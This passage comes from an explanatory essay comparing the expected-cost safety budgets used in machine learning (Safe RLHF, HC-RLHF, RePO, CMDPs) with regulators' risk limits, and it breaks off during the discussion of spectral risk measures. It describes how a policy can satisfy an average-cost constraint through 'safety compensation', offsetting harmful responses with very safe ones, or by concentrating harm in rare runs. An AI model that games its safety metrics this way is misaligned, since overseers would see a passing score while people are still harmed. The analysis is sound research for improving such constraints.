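# Acceptable risk for AI agents: average safety constraints and the limits regulators set

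## What a safety criterion has to specify

A safety criterion is a rule for judging whether the risk from an activity is low enough to allow it. Regulators apply such rules to nuclear power stations, chemical works, aircraft and flood defences, and engineers have argued for decades about how to write them. The same problem now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. In machine learning, the usual requirement is an expected-cost budget, which caps the average harm over many tasks. Safety regulators also set numerical limits on the risk to any one person and on how often accidents kill many people at once.

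An agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its settings determine that rule. Because actions are chosen by probability, the same request can lead to different results. A trajectory is one complete run on one task, from request to end, such as the forty actions it might take to book a flight. Everyone who uses the same version of an agent depends on the same policy, even if that is ten million customers.

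Cost is a number that scores how harmful a response, action or trajectory is. Somebody has to choose the scale, and scales differ. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) grades an agent's tool calls, meaning its commands to outside software. A 3 means almost no chance of a risky outcome, and a 0 means that the agent went ahead without asking its user and a severe outcome was likely. This scale is the reverse of a cost, which rises with harm. It also gives a 1 to both a likely mild outcome and a possible severe one, so readers can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

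### Probability, frequency and expected value

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) separates two things that people call "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of deaths per million tasks. A probability is a degree of belief, and it can apply to something that has never happened. The paper connects the two with a lottery in which someone draws blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a number of 632 or lower. A developer can measure the frequency of an agent's common failures, but a failure that comes once in a thousand years has only a probability, which has to be based on argument and on evidence about similar systems.

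The expected value of a harm is its average, found by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Very different risks can have the same expected value. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of a Dutch engineering textbook, compares a system that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100. Both have an expected value of 0.01 deaths a year.

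Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "risk is probability times consequence" for this reason. They defined a risk as a list of triplets, each made up of something that can happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They wrote that a single number "is not a big enough concept" to communicate that list. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues more narrowly in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that expected loss is useful to a decision maker who focuses on average losses but insufficient for one who gives extra weight to the extremes.

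### Five things to fix

Nobody can check the claim that an agent is "acceptably safe" until it specifies which harm is meant, per what unit the harm is measured, over whom it is averaged, what limit it is compared with, and who set that limit.

A safety criterion first has to specify the harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a risk in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) as the chance that a hazard will affect someone or something of value "in a stipulated way". It has proposed numerical criteria only for a few categories of risk, such as deaths. Counting deaths leaves out a good deal of harm. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives the example of the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy, which is not known to have killed anyone but may have damaged the health of a large number of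 people. Deaths also differ in how many years of life are lost. A fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. For an AI agent, the harms to specify might also include stolen money, leaked records and discrimination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names discrimination among the harms that are hard to capture in a clear estimate.

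The unit used to measure risk can reverse a conclusion about safety. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less deadly per ton of coal but slightly more deadly per employee. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, take this case from earlier work by Wilson and Crouch and consider both measures reasonable. Deaths per ton matter to a country that needs a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per thousand workers. The Health and Safety Executive also varies the unit by hazard, giving the risk from lightning per year, from anaesthesia per operation and from travel per kilometre.

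The risk from an agent can be measured in at least three natural units: per task, per user-year (one person's use of the agent for a year) and per year of operation of the whole service. A change in use can raise some of these measures without raising others. If users delegate twice as many tasks, the risk per user-year doubles but the risk per task is unchanged. If the number of users doubles, the expected yearly death toll doubles but the risk per user-year is unchanged. TU Delft makes the same point with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected toll is one death in a century. With 10 million, it is 100 deaths a year, although each driver's own risk is the same.

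A criterion based on average risk also has to specify who is included in the average. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to a plant's workers. The Health and Safety Executive thought this useful as a check for managers but declined to make it a standard, because the figure depends entirely on who counts as a worker. Adding office staff who never go near the radiation lowers the average without making anyone safer. If an AI company reported its risk per user, counting dormant accounts would have the same effect. The criterion must also specify whether the population includes people other than users, since an agent that sends messages and makes payments can hurt people who never signed up for it. Even with the population settled, some people may object to averaging itself.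 The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observe that a single summary measure can be unsatisfying to people who believe that certain individuals deserve special protection.

The limit can take several forms. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example in which the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage of size X with the help of an AI system may rise by at most Y percentage points. This limits how much the risk of a particular harm can increase from a baseline. Anyone who adopts it has to choose X and Y, and should also specify a time period, since one percentage point a year is a much looser limit than one percentage point a decade.

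DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017), a short guide from a firm that advises on industrial risk, treats those numbers as an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine. Kaplan and Garrick went further and argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A large risk may be worth taking for a large benefit, and a small one is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely. On that view, a fixed limit can only be part of a decision. British practice partly reflects this by combining an upper limit with a duty to weigh further precautions against their cost.

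Industries differ widely in who sets the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. The Health and Safety Executive held that Parliament and the public, rather than a regulator, should make the final judgment on whether the benefits of nuclear power justified its risks.

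Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have much more freedom to set their own limits. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for such models agree to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but they write those thresholds themselves. Signing is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that follows the code is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model or not deploy it. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and report that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way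 to hold the companies to account. Outsiders may therefore end up enforcing limits that the companies chose for themselves.

### Estimates and criteria, "tolerable" and "acceptable"

A safety criterion is a decision about how much risk is too much, whereas a risk estimate is a finding about what an agent will do, and may be wrong. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria, then estimates the risk, then compares the two. The order matters because a company that already knows its estimate can choose a limit just above it.

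Paté-Cornell wants the same separation and holds that the decision maker's preferences should not influence the estimate. Kunreuther and Slovic doubt that any estimate can be free of value judgements, since choosing between deaths per ton and deaths per worker is itself one and comes before any measuring. The two positions can be reconciled by treating the choice of harm, unit and population as part of writing the criterion, where value judgements belong. Once those choices are made, the limit should not affect the estimate.

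The Health and Safety Executive also distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. To accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". In later guidance, the Executive added that society as a whole can tolerate a risk that some of its members would not agree to bear.

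Other writers distinguish less carefully between "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk, or see less need to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry document, uses "acceptable levels of risk" and "tolerable levels" in the same sentence without distinguishing them. DNV considers "acceptability criteria" and "tolerability limits" almost interchangeable. In British usage, though, a developer still has work to do on a risk it calls tolerable, but not on one it calls acceptable.

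### Three invented deployments

Suppose an agent has 10 million users who each delegate 200 tasks a year, for a total of 2 billion tasks. Suppose also that each task has a 10⁻⁸ chance, or 1 in 100 million, of causing a death, for example because the agent orders the wrong medicine. These figures are invented. The example uses deaths so that it can be compared with regulators' numerical limits, which are stated in deaths. The expected number of deaths is 2,000,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 20 a year. Those 20 deaths can arise in at least three ways.

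In deployment A, every task carries the same chance of a death, independently of the others, so each user's risk is 200 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 1 in 500,000. The number of deaths varies from year to year, but it is between 11 and 29 in about 97 years out of 100.

In deployment B, all the deaths fall on 10,000 vulnerable users, perhaps people with a serious illness who rely on the agent to manage their medicines. Each has a 2 × 10⁻³ chance of dying in a given year, or 1 in 500, and the other 9,990,000 users face no risk. If the vulnerable users also delegate 200 tasks each, the chance of a death on one of their tasks is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the average over all tasks.

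In deployment C, the agent normally kills nobody, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer releases a faulty update to the policy all users share, killing 20,000 of the 10,000,000 users at random. A given user's annual risk is the chance of the faulty update times the chance of being among the victims: 0.001 × (20,000 ÷ 10,000,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same as in A. A company that ran this service for ten years would have a 99% chance of causing no deaths.

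The deaths in C are far from independent, but this does not change the mean, because expected values add in the same way whether or not one death makes another more likely. In every case, dividing 20 expected deaths by 2 billion tasks gives 10⁻⁸ per task, and dividing by 10 million users gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ per user-year.

| | A: spread evenly | B: concentrated on a few users | C: all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
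| Expected deaths a year | 10,000,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 20 | 10,000 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 20 | 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 |
| Average risk per task | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Average risk per user-year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Highest yearly risk to any one user | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | about 2 in a billion | about 2 in a billion | 99.9% |

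## Expected-cost budgets and what they leave open

Deployments A, B and C have the same expected number of deaths, and the usual safety requirement in machine learning limits an expected number of this kind. Researchers state this requirement in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of a learner that maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is still the usual reference.

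### The constrained Markov decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a learner that moves through a series of states. In each state it takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a next state. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. For an agent that books travel, the state could be everything it has read and done so far in the task, and the action could be its next command or message. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment.

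A CMDP gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. Over a trajectory of T steps, the problem is to find the policy that will

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here r and c are the reward and cost of each step, and E is the expected value over incoming tasks, the agent's random choices and the random results of its actions. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a simulated walking machine with a speed limit. Each time step above the limit has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, so a budget of 25 lets the machine exceed the limit for an average of 25 steps per run.

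### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The training program subtracts λ (lambda) times the cost from the reward. This λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost, and the program changes it as training proceeds:

1. The model attempts a batch of tasks under its current policy, and the program scores each attempt for reward and cost.
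2. The program averages the costs to estimate the expected cost.
3. It adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a high value of reward − λ × cost become more likely.
4. It raises λ if the average cost was above d. If the average was below d, it lowers λ, though never below zero.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π and multiplier λ that solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

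where R and C are the total reward and total cost of a run.

Suppose an agent can handle a request quickly, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or carefully, with a reward of 6 and no cost. The budget allows an average cost of 1, and training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. At λ = 0.5, the quick way is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and the careful way 6, so training pushes the agent towards the quick way. The average cost rises above 1, and λ rises in response. At λ = 2, the quick way is worth only 2, so the agent becomes careful, the average cost falls below 1, and λ falls. The two ways are worth the same at λ = 1. The best policy within the budget chooses the quick way at random for a quarter of requests, which gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 7.

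The weight on cost, λ, has the same effect with language models. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), Llama and Qwen models wrote several responses to each prompt, and a program kept the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. When λ was too low, the average cost exceeded the limit. Raising λ beyond the value needed to meet the limit made the responses less helpful than they could have been.

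The fourth step is the one that matters for acceptable risk, because it uses only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* points out that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, and so the same change in λ, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it in a few terrible runs.

### Why researchers limit the expected value

Expected-cost budgets are popular largely because they are mathematically convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that expected cost has the same form as expected reward. If a cost c, weighted by λ, is subtracted from the reward r, the expected value of r − λc is the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost, so any algorithm that can maximise a reward can also handle the budget. The probability that a run's total cost exceeds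 some level doesn't split into a sum over steps in the way that expected cost does.

The Lagrangian method also relies on strong duality, which means that the problem with a penalty has the same best value as the problem with a limit. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that CMDPs with expected-cost budgets have this property. The usual condition for it is that some policy stays strictly below the limit. If no response may ever be harmful, a policy can at best meet the limit exactly, so the condition fails and strong duality may fail too.

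Expected-cost budgets also permit simple policies. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites a result from Altman's book showing that, for any policy that uses the full history, some stationary policy has the same expected reward and expected cost. When only expected values matter, a designer can therefore ignore the history without doing worse on either measure.

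Finally, a program can estimate an average from samples. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so by drawing several responses to each prompt and averaging their scores. An exact average would take infinitely many runs, but the estimate improves steadily with more data. A requirement on every run is much harder to check, because no number of good runs can prove that the next one will be good.

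### Safe RLHF: from every response to the average

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the expected-cost budget to language models. Developers were already training these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A single preference score mixes helpfulness with safety, so *Safe RLHF* separated the two. Its crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

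The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, whereas a count of deaths can't go below zero.

Dai and colleagues first formulated the problem as maximising the average reward while keeping the cost at zero or less for every prompt and every response the model might give. They judged that reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they instead limited the average cost over all prompts and responses. They describe the adjustable threshold for this average as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. A lower threshold will usually reduce that probability, but the average cost doesn't determine it.

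The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that produced harmless and harmful responses in roughly equal numbers, and trained it for three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to bring out harmful responses and added the successful ones to the training set. The average cost had to be 0 or less in the first round and −3 or less in the second and third. Crowdworkers judged the model's responses harmful on 53.08% of the evaluation prompts before training and 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The researchers tried seven fixed multipliers, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier on both helpfulness and safety.

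These are large improvements, but the 2.45% does not estimate harm in everyday use, because many of the evaluation prompts were attacks or concerned dangerous subjects. It was also measured separately from the training constraint, which limited the average score. A higher share of harmful responses would have satisfied that constraint equally well if the harmless ones had scored low enough. The method has outlasted the model, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* calls the Safe RLHF formulation the standard one for constrained RLHF.

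### High confidence about the mean

A model can meet the limit on a sample of prompts by luck. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose a method called HC-RLHF that divides the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to be within the limit. It then tests the candidate on the second set and uses the responses to calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true average cost is unlikely to exceed. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

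The developer chooses a tolerance δ, and the method guarantees, under certain assumptions, that

P(E[C] ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is the limit on average cost. One assumption is that prompts after release follow the same pattern as prompts in the test.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small Qwen model with δ = 0.1, meaning the method should fail at most 10% of the time. No run returned a model whose average cost was over the limit. Thirty successes rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the evidence is only just enough to support the guarantee. In a second experiment, they compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits from 0 to −12, with one trial at each. Both methods met the three looser limits, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

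This is an advance for anyone checking whether a model meets its budget, but the budget is still a limit on the mean cost. The pessimistic constraint penalises variation in cost because variation makes the mean harder to estimate, and the penalty shrinks as the number of samples grows. Outside language models, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction about its theorem. With high probability, every policy its method selects has an expected cost within the budget, but any particular run may exceed it.

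### Safety compensation

The simplest way for a harmful policy to meet a limit on average cost is to offset its harmful responses with extremely safe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model responds to two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is (−10 + 5) ÷ 2 = −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

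HC-RLHF's test would not catch this. Suppose that half the responses to 4,000 test prompts have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +5. The standard deviation is 7.5, and the 90% confidence upper bound on the average cost is about −2.35. The model passes comfortably, and a larger test would only bring the bound closer to the average, −2.5.

A cost of −10 means that the cost model scores a response as very clearly harmless, for instance a firm refusal to help with a crime. Using that score to offset the cost of another response is strange, because the refusal does not help the person whom the other response injures.

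Peng and colleagues looked for the effect by training a model whose average cost was already below zero on the training prompts, although the cost model scored nearly half of its responses as unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not make the model safer. Because the average already met the constraint, the algorithm could optimize for helpfulness without correcting the unsafe responses. In further runs with Alpaca-7B, repeated five times from different random starts, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end of training under the average constraint.

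Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Every safe response counts as zero, however safe it is, and every unsafe response keeps its full cost. In the two-prompt example, the average of 0 and 5 is 2.5, so the model fails a limit of zero. This average can equal zero only if the model has no chance of an unsafe response, so the limit restores the requirement that Dai and colleagues had given up.

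In practice, RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost grows with the average of max(C, 0) and never decreases, although the authors cap it to keep training stable. By the end of training, only a few responses in each batch were unsafe.

The paper also compares finished models. The first two columns of figures below come from the cost model's scores on one set of test prompts. The last column comes from GPT-4o's judgements, mostly on other prompts.

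| Model and training | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

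The clearest case is the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost of −6.92 is far below the limit of zero even though the same cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe. The table is weaker evidence that RePO's rectified penalty accounts for the whole improvement. RePO's models also have lower average costs, and these figures don't show how the two methods would compare at the same average. In addition, the Alpaca model in the Safe RLHF row is an earlier release from Dai's team, not a new run under matching conditions. The training runs that began with the average already under the limit isolate the penalty's effect better.

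RePO doesn't make every response safe either, since 4% of the Alpaca model's responses and 9% of the Llama model's still have positive costs. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue against enforcing safety for each response, because that would mean optimising against the worst possible response, an approach they call brittle. They also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the mean cost, as max(E[C] − d, 0), and accept that this enforces safety only in expectation. Their objection to an absolute requirement is fair, but it has less force against RePO, which averages the rectified costs of sampled responses and doesn't need to search for the worst one. In the two-prompt example, their rule doesn't penalise the mean of −2.5, whereas RePO penalises the response with a cost of +5.

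### Averaging without negative costs

Rectifying the costs, or counting only real harms such as deaths, removes the credit for being extra safe, but harmless runs can still offset harmful ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* describes a policy with a cost of zero in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

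The same thing happens within a run. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that low costs early on can offset high costs later, giving the example of a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. The expected risk can be acceptable at the start of the journey even if the risk to those people is high once the robot reaches the passage. For single actions, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. For example, an agent that reads a hundred emails without incident and then wires a customer's savings to a fraudster may still have an acceptable average cost per action.

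### Overspending at random

Under a budget on average damage, the damage done in a particular run can depend on chance, even when every task is identical and every unit of damage is equally bad. Castellano and colleagues show this with a very simple problem in which an agent can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the run. The expected damage must be 5 or less.

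The best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The expected number of left moves is (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5, which uses the budget exactly, but the actual number varies widely between runs. The agent does more than 5 units of damage whenever its first six moves are all to the left, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33%. It does more than 10 units in 13% of runs and more than 20 in 2%. In one run out of six, it goes right immediately and does no damage.

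Another policy goes left exactly five times and then right. It has the same expected reward and the same expected damage, but its damage never exceeds 5. An expected-cost budget gives no reason to prefer it. This policy isn't stationary, because the agent has to remember how many times it has gone left. The theorem that lets designers ignore history guarantees a stationary policy with the same averages, but it doesn't cover how the damage varies from run to run.

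A modern agent can usually read the record of its own task, so it could keep a count of the damage it has done, but training under an expected-cost budget doesn't reward it for doing so. Castellano and colleagues make this count part of the state and require the agent to stay within its damage limit with probability one, which is an almost-sure constraint.

### Rare and severe harm

An expected-cost budget does restrict severe harm to some extent, provided that costs can't be negative. If a cost of c or more happens with probability p, it contributes at least p × c to the mean. The mean is at most d, so p can be at most d ÷ c. This is Markov's inequality:

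P(C ≥ c) ≤ d/c.

Suppose the budget is an average cost of 0.01 per task, and a disaster, such as emptying someone's bank account, has a cost of 1,000. The probability of a disaster is then at most 0.01 ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That is a low risk for a single task, but over 2 billion tasks a year, the budget allows up to 20,000 disasters on average.

An agent can reach this bound by causing a disaster in one task out of 100,000 and no harm in the rest. To allow only one disaster a year, the budget would have to be 20,000 times smaller, at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per task. Because the same budget also covers minor mistakes, an agent that never caused a disaster could then make only 1,000 small errors in 2 billion tasks, if each error costs 1. A single limit on the mean can allow many small errors and still keep disasters rare only if the cost scale gives disasters an enormously higher cost.

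An expected-cost budget allows far more disasters if costs can be negative. A learned cost model might score harmless tasks at −10. If the average must be zero or less, a cost of 1,000 can then occur in almost 1% of tasks, which would mean nearly 20 million disasters a year.

### The case for the average

The best defence of an expected-cost budget is that it counts every harm equally. If each death has a cost of 1, the expected cost per task times the number of tasks is the expected number of deaths, so a lower average means fewer expected deaths for the same number of tasks. Other criteria can favour a deployment that causes more deaths. In a fourth invented deployment, all 10 million users face a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Compared with deployment B, the highest risk to any one user falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200,000, but the expected number of deaths rises from 20 to 50 a year. A rule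 based only on the risk to the worst-off user would still favour the fourth deployment.

The argument can also be made from self-interest. Someone who knew they would be one of the 10 million users, but not which one, would sensibly choose B, where their risk would be 2 in a million, over the fourth deployment, where it would be 5 in a million. Stricter constraints also tend to make agents less useful. Wachi and colleagues note that policies which must be safe with probability one usually earn less reward, and for a medical agent, lost reward could include patients it fails to help.

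Much of this is right, but it supports minimising expected harm, whereas a budget only requires keeping expected harm under a limit. Once the average is under that limit, the Lagrangian method lowers the penalty on harm, and training focuses more on increasing reward. Dai and colleagues saw this in their third round, when the model was already safe enough and training tended to maintain its level of harmlessness rather than improve it. A developer who wants the fewest deaths would have to keep reducing the limit for as long as the benefit was worth it.

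The defence also depends on costs that measure how much harm is done. A count of deaths does this, but Safe RLHF's scores come from rankings. In its model, a score of +5 means odds of about 150 to 1 that an annotator would rank the response as more harmful than a borderline one. A response can be clearly harmful without being especially destructive, so the sum of these scores doesn't measure total harm, even if the cost model makes no errors.

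The harder disagreement is about whether the total is all that matters. In B, the 10,000 vulnerable users probably know who they are, so a calculation that assumes they could be any user can't reassure them. Each has a 1 in 500 chance of dying this year from a service that is harmless to everyone else. In C, a year has either no deaths or 20,000, so no year could have the average of 20. People who object to these deployments may accept that each death counts equally and still think that the distribution matters too. The case for the average therefore supports a limit on expected harm but gives little reason to make it the only limit.

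### The budget applied to A, B and C

If each death has a cost of 1 and every other outcome a cost of 0, the expected cost is 10⁻⁸ per task in all three deployments. A budget d of 10⁻⁸ or more therefore admits all three, and any smaller budget rejects all three. With exact averages, the multiplier would also receive the same correction in each case, and HC-RLHF could only increase confidence that the mean is 10⁻⁸.

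A developer might distinguish A from B by changing the costs. If a vulnerable user's death were assigned a cost of 10 instead of 1, B would fail a budget that A passes. But this would put a rule about who bears the risk into the cost scale, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it.

Even this does not work for C. The cost function scores one trajectory at a time, and a fatal trajectory in C can be identical to one in A, with the same wrong medicine and the same death. But in C one faulty update causes 20,000 of these trajectories, and a score for a single run cannot reflect that.

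## Limits on the whole distribution of cost

An expected-cost budget limits only the mean. The natural remedy is to limit more of the distribution, such as how often cost is high, how high it is in the worst runs, or how high it may be in any run. These constraints restrain severe harm better than a limit on the average does, but they don't by themselves distinguish deployments A, B and C.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 runs of an agent, 900 have a cost of 0, 80 a cost of 10 and 20 a cost of 100. The mean cost is (80 × 10 + 20 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 2.8, so the agent meets an expected-cost budget of 3.

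### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that cost exceeds a set level. With a level d and an allowed probability δ (delta), it requires

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

The example agent's cost exceeds 20 in 2% of runs, so it meets a limit of 5%. Engineers also express this constraint as a limit on the value at risk (VaR). The 95% VaR is the lowest cost that at least 95% of runs do not exceed, which is 10 for this agent.

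Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider VaR particularly useful when failure is well defined, as when a robot hits an obstacle. But VaR does not measure how large costs are beyond the threshold. If the worst 20 runs had a cost of 10,000 instead of 100, the agent would still pass, although its mean cost would be 200.8. A chance constraint is therefore not just a stricter expected-cost budget.

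A limit on the whole distribution of cost is also harder to train for, because the set of policies that meet it is generally nonconvex. A search that improves a policy in small steps can therefore get stuck. Chow and colleagues' algorithms provably converge, but only to policies that are the best among similar ones.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show that the extra difficulty does not necessarily require extra data. Their method builds a table of the probability that a run will overspend from each combination of state, remaining cost budget and time step. It works backwards from the end of the run, using the most pessimistic transition probabilities that fit the data. It rounds costs up and the budget down, so rounding does not understate the risk. The same data can be used to check every candidate policy.

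Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor for later steps, ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and ρ is the safety margin. Halving the safety margin quadruples the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better under these conditions.

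The chance-constrained method was tested on a simulated power network with a battery, where the probability of too much overload on the lines could be at most 15%. A comparison method capped expected overload at a level low enough to guarantee the same limit by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples for each pair of state and action, the chance-constrained method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. The comparison method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million, it earned only about 0.2% less reward, so the main advantage of limiting the probability directly in this test was that it required far less data.

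The guarantee assumes a finite table and a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, however long that takes. An agent whose state includes everything it has read has far too many states for a table. Lu and Yi also offer a method that doesn't need a table, which trains a policy and then checks it on fresh runs. With one constraint, 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, this check requires about 74,000 runs by their formula. If the policy fails the check, the method returns "UNRESOLVED".

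### Conditional value at risk and spectral measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the cost within the worst stated fraction of outcomes. For a worst fraction β (beta), it equals

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] ÷ β }.

In the example, the worst 5% of runs are the 20 with a cost of 100 and 30 of those with a cost of 10. Their average cost, the CVaR, is (2,000 + 300) ÷ 50 = 46. The formula gives the same answer at ν = 10, since 10 + (0.02 × 90) ÷ 0.05 = 46. If the worst 20 runs each had a cost of 10,000, the CVaR would rise to 4,006. The formula is useful in training because it turns a tail average into an ordinary expected value with one extra number, ν, to learn.

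A single CVaR limit can be tractable. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) prove in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that an algorithm can solve their version of the problem in polynomial time when there is one kind of payoff. With several kinds, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. A developer who wants separate limits on injury, financial loss and leaked data may face this harder problem.

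Somebody also has to choose β, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that one value suits every application, since a medical adviser should be more cautious than a creative-writing tool. They train a single language model whose user can select the level of caution. Their objective takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. A prompt that always produces a harmful response therefore affects the objective only in proportion to its frequency, however small β is.

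A spectral risk measure generalises CVaR. It is a weighted average of cost quantiles:

ρ(C) = ∫₀¹ w(q) Q(q) dq.

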